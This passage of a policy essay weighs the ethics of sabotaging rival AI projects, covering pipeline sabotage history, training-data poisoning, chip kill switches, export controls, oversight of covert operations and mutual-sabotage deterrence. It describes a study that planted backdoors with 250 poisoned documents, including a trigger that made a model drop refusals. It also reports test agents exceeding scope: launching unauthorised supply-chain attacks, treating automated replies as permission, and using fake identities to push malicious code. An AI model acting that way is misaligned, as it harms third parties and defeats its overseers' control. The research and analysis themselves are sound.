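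There are good reasons to doubt Reed's account. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused 82 Blast*, Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region at the time, says he knew of only one gas explosion there that year, in April, while Reed placed his in the summer. Pchelintsev blames poor construction, because workers had laid a pipe in marshland without weights to hold it down or a bend to absorb temperature changes. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, retold Reed's version in Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), but it had found no government records to support it and put the blast around Halloween. Inside Story, discussing a book by the political scientist Thomas Rid, adds that technology experts thought such code would have been almost impossible to hide in the basic software of 1982.

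Pchelintsev had his own reasons to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB. Still, the evidence for the explosion is largely Reed's word. Corn and Jensen present the explosion as fact among their examples of peacetime sabotage, but the thin evidence makes it a weaker example than it looks.

If the story is true, it is a poor argument for secret sabotage. Reed says that American air defence officers feared a missile launch or a small nuclear detonation until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry. The Soviets had no one to reassure them, and Matt Bivens, in The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier*, asks whether anyone had considered that they might take the blast for a nuclear attack. He also accuses the planners of not caring whether they killed no one or thousands.

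Weiss and Reed could reply that the Soviets had little ground to complain if the technology they stole didn't work. But a hidden flaw in a chemical plant could hurt workers who had stolen nothing. American officials had already found a better method. When the Commerce Department caught the KGB's unit using a front company to buy a banned computer in the 1970s, officials filled the shipping container with sandbags instead and enclosed a note. The buyers didn't get the computer, and no one was put at risk by relying on faulty equipment.

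The Farewell operation doesn't support selling a doctored AI chip to a company that pays for it, because that company isn't a thief. A closer parallel would be an American developer feeding corrupted answers to accounts that it believed were harvesting its model's output. Anthropic accuses several Chinese firms of such harvesting. People who later used a model trained on the corrupted answers would have reason to complain, even if the harvesters had little.

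The operation's effect on trust doesn't carry over well either. Weiss thought the operation would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then reject everything their spies brought home. Reed says the aim from the start was to make all Soviet equipment suspect. Spreading distrust of stolen goods does little harm to honest people. Sabotaging goods on open sale would make buyers everywhere doubt their chips, including buyers in countries with no part in the dispute, and honest manufacturers would lose customers. It would also go against the UN's voluntary norm on supply chains.

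### What 250 documents can do

Researchers used to assume that poisoning a language model required controlling a certain percentage of its training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model trained on about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

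The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger phrase. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish. The team also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. That made 24 combinations, and they trained a model on each three times, for a total of 72 models.

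The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes more random. A rise of 50 already means noticeably worse writing, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

A separate experiment tested a more harmful behavior. The team further trained Meta's chatbot model Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The resulting model generally refused harmful requests but complied when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the model did about as well on standard tests as one trained without the poisoned examples.

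These results have important limits. A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading ones. Developers also train models further to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive a realistic version of this further training. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

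Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the developer can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. It also thinks an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the dataset, rather than writing enough of them.

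Planting 250 poisoned documents in a rival's training data might give a saboteur a hidden trigger, but this research gives no reason to think it would delay the rival or make its model less capable, which is what a state that fears superintelligence wants. The poisoned models worked normally until the trigger appeared. Help Net Security is therefore only partly right to conclude from the research that data poisoning is a low-cost method of sabotage.

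### Shared data and models

A hidden switch does nothing until someone uses its trigger phrase, and in the experiments that checked, similar phrases mostly failed to set it off. But the saboteur can't control who ends up with the switch or who else discovers the phrase, so the weapon is less precise than it may sound.

The poisoning study shows how much AI researchers share. Souly and colleagues used text from the Pile, a public collection, and began some experiments from partly trained models that another group had published. Poison in those sources would have reached their laboratory and many others. They also cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which developers all over the world train on.

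A state that corrupts public text to sabotage a rival's model may also harm a Brazilian hospital building a tool to sort emergency patients, or the state's own laboratories. It could quietly filter the corrupted documents out of its own country's datasets, but developers elsewhere would remain exposed. A public warning would protect them, but it would also alert the rival.

Secret corruption is harder to contain if the rival publishes the corrupted model's weights, because thousands of people may download and adapt it, and nobody can recall the copies. Stuxnet's makers programmed their worm to stop spreading after a set date.

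Under the law of war, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker uses a method they cannot direct at a specific target. Poisoning public data is indiscriminate in this sense, whatever the saboteur intends. Tampering with a private dataset inside the rival's laboratory is much more selective, but only while the resulting model stays there.

### When sabotage makes a model more dangerous

Hendrycks and colleagues describe covert sabotage that leaves a rival with a poor model. If the model is obviously bad, its developer will probably discard it. But if the saboteur has hidden the damage well, the developer may unknowingly use a faulty model to write software, advise doctors or run machinery. If the model ended up in a missile-warning system, it would also endanger the saboteur's own people.

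The saboteur also can't be sure of damaging the right abilities. A developer gives a model the skills to do dangerous things and, partly through separate training, the tendency to refuse to do them. In the Llama experiment, the poisoned model kept its general abilities but stopped refusing when the trigger appeared. The researchers intended this result, so it doesn't prove that clumsy sabotage would do the same, but it does show that a model can be corrupted without becoming less capable.

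This is a serious problem for a state that fears loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues say that keeping control of AI systems that design their own successors requires controlling the first step. Secretly corrupting the model that takes that step can only make it harder to control. Its developers would be trying to understand a model that doesn't match their training records, and if it performed badly, they might blame their safety measures and remove them.

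Supporters could answer that a sufficiently weak model will never start designing capable successors, so weakening it improves safety even if it also introduces faults. This is a fair point about crude sabotage that leaves a model barely usable. But a saboteur who wants that result can get it more reliably by interrupting the training run, which leaves no faulty model to give people bad advice.

A saboteur who corrupts a model also takes on a continuing responsibility for it. If he learns that a hospital has started using it, he must either warn the hospital, which may expose the operation, or leave its patients at risk. A state that is entitled to stop a training run should therefore normally interrupt it, openly or secretly, rather than corrupt the model. The exception is a model that is certain never to leave the laboratory, but a saboteur can rarely be sure of that.

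### Backdoors and tracking in Nvidia's chips

Governments already suspect that AI chips contain hidden features. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in its H20, a chip made for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features, and claims by American experts that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either feature.

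Nvidia denied the charge. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. He argued that hackers would exploit any such feature and that customers would lose trust in American technology.

TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* describes the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they can be exported. Its sponsors want to catch chips that smugglers divert to China. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend location features, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small rogue states. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

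That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could comply.

Nvidia has since moved closer to the sponsors' position. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Nvidia's software to verify where their chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

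In early December it was still unclear whether the bill would become law. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it when The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) appeared in November. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published on 3 December, the head of an advocacy group estimated an up to 65% chance that Congress would pass at least a couple of the pending chip measures.

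The Chip Security Act would let the authorities learn where a chip is, but not turn it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would require advanced chips to check that they have a valid licence before connecting. The Chinese regulator therefore had good reason to worry about where American policy might lead, but it never showed that anything was wrong with the H20. The accusation also suited the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

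Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. American export limits may explain much of that, so the figure is a poor measure of lost trust.

### Does disclosure make it acceptable?

A lender may fit a car with a device that stops it from starting if the borrower misses payments. If the contract allows this, the lender isn't sabotaging the car. Perhaps a chip with an off switch is likewise just a product sold with conditions.

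This seems right for location checks. A disclosed check damages nothing, and a buyer who dislikes it can decline the chip. Hiding the check would be spying, though not sabotage.

An off switch is harder to excuse. Disclosing it removes the deception and lets the buyer prepare, for instance by keeping medical records on other machines. But a clinic that rents servers from the buyer has not agreed to the switch. If the American government shuts down those servers, it owes the clinic the same justification it would owe for hacking them.

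The terms of sale also matter. A buyer can reasonably accept a chip that stops working if he passes it to a smuggler. He has less reason to accept one that the US government can disable whenever it thinks its security requires it, because he can't predict or avoid the shutdown. If the seller adds the switch in an update after the purchase, it wasn't a condition of sale. Agreement also means less when no other supplier sells a comparable chip.

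Timing also matters. Under Foster's plan, a smuggled chip without a licence would presumably fail at the outset, before anyone depended on it. A chip that stops working after two years of use may disable a hospital's appointment system.

Reber's point about hackers applies even to a publicly known switch, because anyone who stole the means of operating it could shut down machines in many countries at once. Reber distinguished such a switch from optional software that customers control, and a company could sensibly offer that software while refusing to build the switch.

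Disclosure can't make doctored chips or poisoned data acceptable, because they work only if the victim doesn't know about them. A seller can tell a customer that a chip checks its location and still make the sale, but nobody would buy a chip knowing it was designed to start giving wrong answers at a later date.

### Refusing to sell

Export controls are open and break nothing, but they still need a justification. Unlike a shopkeeper choosing his customers, a government that bans exports stops a willing seller from dealing with a willing buyer, and others may suffer for it.

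Fabre's *Economic Statecraft* (2018) asks whether states may use sanctions and conditional aid despite the harm they do to civilians. She defends some of these measures as ways of protecting human rights. By that standard, a government could easily justify keeping chips from an army that is preparing an unjust attack. As with spying, wanting to keep its own companies ahead would not justify this, though politicians often have both motives. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the Chip Security Act would limit adversaries' access to computing power and secure American jobs.

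Controls can also be much less targeted than sabotage. Spoiling a training run hurts one developer, while a chip ban affects every university and hospital in the country that wanted the chips, and sometimes other countries too. According to The Standard, the US Commerce Department announced curbs on 17 November 2026 on exports of advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent computing power. Those curbs could also keep chips from Malaysian researchers who have done nothing wrong.

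The proposed Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China. This needs a stronger reason than refusing to sell American goods, because it interferes with what other countries may sell.

People who can't buy new chips keep the ones they have, and they can look for substitutes or make their own. Withholding a benefit usually requires less justification than destroying something, though this has limits, as when the benefit is medicine for the sick.

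The Soviet case suggests that refusing to sell technology to a rival can work but has drawbacks. Weiss cites a former Soviet science adviser who wrote in 1994 that the country had trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had never built a supercomputer. Other weaknesses in the Soviet economy surely contributed. But the Soviets also stole some of what they could not buy, and American officials then used the theft as an opportunity for sabotage.

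Today's export controls have led to smuggling. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, although Nvidia says the amounts smuggled are insignificant. A government can respond to smuggling with milder measures than doctoring chips, such as inspecting the data centres that bought the original chips. It can't claim that refusing to sell has failed until it has seriously tried to enforce its ban.

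## Can secret operations be held to moral limits?

Export controls are public, so the people they hurt can protest, sue or lobby for repeal. The victims of secret sabotage can't, and some never learn that they are victims.

Secrecy can still be defended on moral grounds because it may make retaliation less likely. A president who learns privately that a foreign state has spoiled a training run can let the matter drop or complain through diplomats. If the sabotage becomes public, he may feel he has to retaliate to avoid looking weak. A little evidence supports this. Analysts at the Cato Institute, an American think tank, used data on cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that attacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them. But they don't show that secrecy was the reason, and sabotaging an attempt to build superintelligence might provoke a much angrier response.

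People usually hold officials to moral limits by asking for their reasons and checking whether those reasons were true. Britain's National Cyber Force, an offensive cyber unit created in 2020, generally does not acknowledge its operations because it thinks doing so would help adversaries improve their defences, according to its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). This is probably true, but it still leaves the public with no way to find out whether the operations stay within moral limits.

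### Who may order sabotage?

In Britain, ministers approve the National Cyber Force's operations, and the foreign and defence secretaries are jointly accountable for them. The force needs warrants or authorisations under the laws that govern British spying, and lawyers advise on domestic and international law before anyone approves an operation. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews how the force uses several of its legal powers. A parliamentary committee oversees the force, and a special tribunal can hear complaints, but a Chinese developer whose training run was sabotaged won't complain if it thinks its own engineers caused the failure.

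American law requires the president to approve each covert action in a written finding and report it to Congress's intelligence committees. Clandestine military cyber operations need no finding because a 2018 statute classes them as traditional military activity, but the Pentagon must notify the armed services committees of certain sensitive operations within 48 hours. Neither process normally involves a judge, but the FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy, summarised in Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026), includes court-authorised tools for disrupting computer systems when ordinary investigation is not enough.

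These arrangements make it harder for a rogue officer to launch an unauthorized operation, but they protect foreigners much less. Members of Congress answer to American voters, who may welcome damage to a Chinese laboratory, and nobody in the process represents a clinic whose servers are in the same building. An essay from the Foreign Policy Centre, a British think tank, argues that political leaders are morally responsible for the consequences of their decisions and should serve the national interest and "perhaps" some broader common good. That "perhaps" is too weak a commitment for sabotage, because foreigners suffer most of the harm.

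One partial remedy would be for a lawyer with security clearance to argue the foreigners' side before ministers decide. America's secret surveillance court can already appoint an outside lawyer to question the government's case.

### Companies and activists

States claim a standing that private groups lack. Other governments can hold a state responsible for what it does, and a state can negotiate an agreement and then order its own people to keep it. A company can't promise a foreign power that the attacks will stop. Its motives are also suspect, because an AI developer that wrecked a rival's training run for safety's sake would also benefit from eliminating the competition.

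An activist who thinks a laboratory is about to lose control of its model may have good motives, but nobody chose her to decide for everyone else, and she usually knows less than a government. Fabre's defence of Mayer, the scientist who gave Germany's secrets to the British, shows that an unauthorised person can sometimes act rightly. But Mayer passed on information for a government to assess. A worried engineer can do the same by going to a regulator, which is far less dangerous than breaking the machines on her own judgement.

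Americans have long debated a related question, whether a company may strike back at someone who breaks into its systems. Supporters point out that the police can't keep up. Americans reported losing more than $20.87 billion to cybercrime in 2025, according to Athrappully (2026), in *Trump administration announces threat disruption center to combat cybercrime*. But a company in a hurry may hit the wrong machine. Microsoft was criticized in 2013 for harming innocent third parties when it took down Citadel, a network of hijacked computers, according to a retired US Army lawyer in IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?*. Hacking back is also a crime in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

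In March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector" against adversary networks, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage* (2026). The strategy gave companies no new right, because it can't amend a criminal statute. In July Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private captains raid enemy ships. According to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*, the bill would let licensed hackers attack foreign individuals, groups or entities that the president holds responsible for cyberattacks on Americans, and keep a share of what they seize.

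*Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) reports that Lee's bill did not pass, but that President Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August creating a more limited programme. Vetted companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal organisations under government contracts. Two officials, one chosen by the attorney general and one by the homeland security secretary, must approve their actions, and a company may have to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its agreement. The programme excludes state-linked hackers. Its legal basis is an exception for law enforcement that no court has applied to a private company acting for the government.

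Outsiders know little about how the Trump administration's plan to let private companies hack foreign cybercriminals will work. The presidential memorandum authorizing this has a classified annex, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) notes that the public text does not explain how officials will choose targets. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, expects that the companies' overseas operations will almost certainly break local law, according to Latina Lista's *New Trump Memo Would Let Private Companies Launch Cyberattacks on Foreign Criminals* (2026).

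By late 2026, American companies could apply to hack criminals on the government's behalf, but they were not allowed to strike back on their own or to attack a rival state's AI laboratory. The contract model is better than Lee's because the government chooses the targets and remains answerable for them. Paying hackers a share of what they seize gives them an incentive to seize things they shouldn't.

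A government that decided to sabotage a rival's AI would be tempted to hire an AI company, because such companies have some of the best tools and experts. It should not hire the target's competitors, because it could put little trust in their advice about whether the target was dangerous.

### Published tests for responsible operations

The National Cyber Force designs its operations to be "accountable, precise and calibrated". It uses "accountable" to mean legal, ethical and consistent with national values. Precise operations are carefully timed and targeted, based on a deep understanding of the systems involved. Planners calibrate an operation by assessing its likely impact, including the risk of escalation, and adjusting as circumstances change.

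These principles resemble discrimination and proportionality, but they are so broad that almost any government could claim to follow them. Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) proposed more specific tests in *Responsible Cyber Offense* and compared two intrusions. Russian hackers put a backdoor, or hidden entrance, into a widely used SolarWinds software product, then disabled almost all copies of the backdoor without using them and concentrated on a few chosen networks. Hackers whom the White House identified as Chinese government operatives broke into every vulnerable Microsoft Exchange email server they could find and left backdoors with easily guessed passwords, which opened tens of thousands of networks to criminals. Adams and colleagues consider the first operation somewhat responsible and the second reckless.

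The left-hand column lists their tests, and the right-hand column applies each one to AI.

| Test | What it would require of someone sabotaging AI |
|---|---|
| Test tools before using them | Rehearse on a copy of the target network, which is hard if outsiders don't know how the laboratory's systems fit together |
| Avoid indiscriminate targeting | Leave public training data alone |
| Respect forbidden targets at every stage | Don't reach the laboratory by way of a hospital's equipment |
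| Constrain automation | Give self-spreading software firm boundaries and a way to stop it |
| Keep third parties out of backdoors | Don't plant a trigger in a model that strangers could find and use |
| Supervise the operators | Get political approval, control technical quality and keep logs for later review |

Victims can sometimes tell whether an attack passed these tests. An investigator who finds a guessable password or a hijacked medical device can tell that the attacker was careless without seeing the attacker's orders. Adams and colleagues also think rivals are more likely to accept limits on reckless methods than a ban on methods that everyone finds useful.

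But the tests cover only method, so a state could pass all six while destroying the work of a laboratory that threatened nobody. They also suit espionage better than sabotage, because a spy can usually be careful and still get what he came for, while a saboteur has to damage something. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, notes that states still have no commonly accepted framework for telling responsible cyberattacks from irresponsible ones.

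British doctrine is also in some tension with the case for interrupting a training run rather than corrupting a model. The National Cyber Force finds that it often achieves more by making a system work badly over time than by shutting it down, because an adversary may quickly replace a system that has plainly failed. It also seeks to undermine an adversary's confidence in its data. These methods may be fairly safe against a terrorist group's messaging network, but using them against an AI developer could leave a faulty model that other people go on to use.

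### Persistent engagement and pre-positioning

American forces have followed a doctrine of "persistent engagement" since 2018. They try to compete with adversaries "on a recurring basis" (quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy*, 2022) rather than wait to respond to an attack. The 2026 strategy takes a harder line. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) describes a renewed effort to deter, degrade and disrupt adversaries.

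Britain's force also says it operates daily, so the two countries may behave more alike than their documents suggest. But the British principles are about how to conduct an operation, whereas persistent engagement is mainly about how often to act. That is a poor moral starting point, because necessity has to be judged for each operation, and officials who regard constant action as normal may stop judging it. Cato's analysts argued that policy changes in Trump's first term raised the risk of escalation without making operations more effective. Their data predate those changes, so this was a prediction, but nobody has published evidence that refutes it.

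American agencies warn that Chinese state-sponsored hackers are hiding in the networks of critical infrastructure so that they can disrupt it in a future crisis or war, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). Security experts call this pre-positioning. The best-known group accused of it is Volt Typhoon. The United States links the group to the Chinese government, which denies controlling it.

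Pre-positioning alone is not sabotage, because it breaks nothing, but it is still worse than ordinary spying. If a man copies his neighbour's house key without using it, he has damaged nothing, but the neighbour has good reason to change the locks. Hackers inside a water company's network are preparing to harm people who have no part in any dispute, and would also fail the test that forbids such targets at every stage.

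MAIM could require much the same thing, because a state that wants to be able to sabotage a rival's training run at short notice may need access to the laboratory beforehand. Access to a dedicated training cluster would be easier to justify than access to a city's water supply. But a victim who discovered the intrusion could not easily tell whether the intruder meant to watch, to sabotage the project if it became dangerous, or to sabotage it soon regardless.

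### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can read a government's laws and published principles, and sometimes examine malware, but they can rarely check whether the government followed its principles. An article in Lawfare states that the National Cyber Force has never conducted an offensive operation in peacetime, although the force reports daily operations against states, terrorists and criminals. The article may define "offensive" more narrowly. Even so, disagreement among experts over whether a country has conducted any offensive operations makes it hard to judge whether its operations are proportionate.

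The force also concedes that it often struggles to measure what its operations achieve. It can usually tell that a machine has stopped working, but not how much this has set the adversary back. Its estimate of a second operation's benefit may therefore rest on a guess about the first. The force also funds the research network behind RUSI's *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026). Some of the people best placed to study the subject therefore depend on it for money, which makes their work less independent, though not wrong for that reason.

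Governments could keep operations secret for a limited time. An agency could record in advance whom it expected to harm and what it hoped to achieve, have a judge compare this record with the outcome, and publish most of the file after a fixed number of years. Innocent victims could then claim compensation. Delayed publication would not help anyone at the time, but officials may write more honest estimates if they expect the public to read them eventually.

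### Blaming the wrong party

Secrecy protects a saboteur partly by making other people look guilty. Attackers often work through somebody else's hacked router, so investigators may first suspect a company that was itself a victim. Adams and colleagues add that spies and saboteurs often use the same tools to get in, and that a clumsy spy can break things by accident. A government may therefore identify the right intruder but misjudge his intent.

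AI has increased the number of possible attackers, as the break-ins during tests earlier in 2026 showed. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website for health statistics, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). On the fifth day of an AI-assisted attack on Britain's benefits department, millions of claimants could not use many online services and the government had still not said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Some disruptions have no attacker. American authorities said that a series of outages affecting banks and air traffic control in autumn 2026 was unrelated to cyberattacks.

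Evidence that sounds strong can still point to an innocent state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators initially see a 10% chance that a particular state attacked a data centre. They then find malware that resembles the state's own. They would expect such a match 90% of the time if the state was guilty and 5% of the time if it was innocent. In 1,000 such cases, the state would be guilty in 100, and the malware would match in 90 of those. The state would be innocent in the other 900, and the malware would match in 45 of those. So 45 of the 135 matches, or one in three, would point to an innocent state.

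A second clue of the same strength would raise the probability of guilt to about 97%, but only if the two clues were independent. Someone who copied the state's malware to frame it would probably copy its working hours and usual servers too.

No treaty specifies how sure a state must be before it responds to an attack. The UN cyber norms call for states to substantiate accusations but set no threshold. The standard should rise with the harm the response would do. A probability of two in three may be enough to summon an ambassador for an explanation, but it is far too low to justify wrecking a laboratory. Before doing irreversible damage, a government should be about as sure as a criminal court must be to convict, and it should have evidence that the other government ordered the attack and meant to cause damage.

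While the investigation continues, a company can disconnect its machines, close the security hole and restore its backups without knowing who broke in. It needs to identify the attacker only before responding in a way that would harm someone else.

Fabre would let an official act on good evidence that turns out to be misleading. That seems right, provided the official has tried to find out whether it is misleading. The obvious way to find out is to show the accused the evidence and hear their answer, but a government planning secret retaliation can't do that. The government should at least let someone outside the operation try to prove the evidence wrong, such as a judge or an allied government that doesn't share its suspicions.

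A government should not secretly sabotage a rival unless it is prepared to confess if someone else is blamed. If the United States spoiled a Chinese training run and China blamed Taiwan, American officials would know that their actions had put an innocent party in danger. They would then also have a duty to tell China the truth, at least privately.

### Can AI agents stay within their orders?

Governments have a growing incentive to hand such operations to AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network and expected that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). A typical run took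 about 15 hours and cost $168.

An agent that can break into one network may also enter neighbouring ones. In September 2026 AISI published results from a simulation that tested whether models would attack software outside their assigned targets. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

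GPT-6 Astra often requested permission before acting. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human officer who treated an automated reply as an order to attack would soon be dismissed.

The rates don't predict what would happen in a real operation. The model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to prevent this behaviour, but a government using the model for sabotage would have to switch them off too, because they are meant to block attacks. In this respect, the test is closer to a government's use of the model than to an ordinary customer's.

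AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) also describes a case outside a simulation, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs in July. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, it had also mistakenly led them to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits. These are serious excuses for the agents' behaviour, but military planners can also make mistakes when they instruct agents.

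Like an AI agent, Stuxnet acted without supervision once its makers released it. But its limits were written into its code, so it could not decide to reach Natanz faster through another factory. An AI agent has to interpret its limits, and a more resourceful agent can find more ways around an obstacle.

Even a modest failure rate adds up over repeated operations. If the 6.3% figure held in real operations and each operation was independent, a state that ran ten would have a 48% chance of at least one unauthorised attack. At 29.2%, the chance would be nearly 97%.

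Supporters of delegation can argue that human hackers also exceed their orders and get tired, and that a better model might make fewer mistakes. That may prove true, but the evidence so far doesn't establish it, and the newer OpenAI models in AISI's simulation strayed more often than the older ones. OpenAI cautioned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

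Testing will not remove all the doubt. Participants in the workshop the Lieber Institute described thought a commander acting in good faith might be unable to learn enough about an AI-enabled cyber tool to judge whether relying on it was reasonable. They also worried that fast operations encourage people to accept a system's output without checking it. The FBI's strategy subjects its AI agents to human review, which is sensible as long as the reviewer has the time and knowledge to say no.

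An AI agent could still help to plan an operation or look for faults in a replica of the target. During the sabotage itself, a person should approve every step that could damage something, and technical barriers should keep the agent away from systems other than the target. Those barriers are easy to build in a laboratory but much harder in a rival's network, where the saboteur doesn't control the machines. If they can't be built, the government should not send the agent. An official who sends it anyway, knowing that such agents stray beyond their targets, is responsible for any damage it does.

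## Would an accepted practice of mutual sabotage make states safer?

A single act of sabotage could be justified even if a general practice of sabotage would be a disaster. A father may be right to run a red light to get his bleeding son to hospital, but the roads would be dangerous if every worried driver did the same. MAIM's supporters propose a general practice, in which states expect sabotage and remain vulnerable to it, because they think states will sabotage each other's AI anyway and will do less damage if everyone knows the rules.

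### How MAIM would work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the usual argument for racing to build human-level AI, which they describe as a prisoner's dilemma. If two states both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race they get 2 each instead of 3. The dilemma still helps explain the purpose of MAIM, because a state that expects its rivals to sabotage a solitary bid for superintelligence can no longer count on getting 4 points.

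The threat works only if each side's projects are open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues compare restraint in protecting these projects to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

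States would also explain the escalation ladder to each other, discuss which projects they could not tolerate, and inspect each other's data centres. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, though Hendrycks and Khoja think verification and enforcement would make it more stable. They present MAIM as a stopgap that could last some years, until states can move to something more reliable.

MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, which its name recalls. A nuclear power hides some of its missiles in submarines so that it can hit back after an attack, which deters its enemy from attacking. Under MAIM, a state disables its rival's project before the rival can use it. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

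| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to bring dominance or escape control |
| The threatened response | Retaliation | Sabotage before the system is ready |
| What carrying out the threat achieves | Little, because deterrence has already failed | Delay, and perhaps prevention |
| What stays open to attack | Cities | AI projects |

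Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear trigger, a visible attack and a known attacker. They find all seven missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM depends on the particular features of AI, not on a resemblance to nuclear deterrence. They are right that a different mechanism could work for different reasons, but MAIM still needs states to recognise a dangerous project.

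### Red lines and poor visibility

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without people. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as anyone could react. Developers can also approach the line in small steps, since each new model speeds up human researchers a little more. They could do this unintentionally, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do.

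Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

A vague red line causes more trouble when it restricts AI development than when it forbids attacks on power grids. States don't attack power grids in the ordinary course of business, so they can easily keep well away from that line. But developers train better models all the time, and many of those models bring them closer to a recursion.

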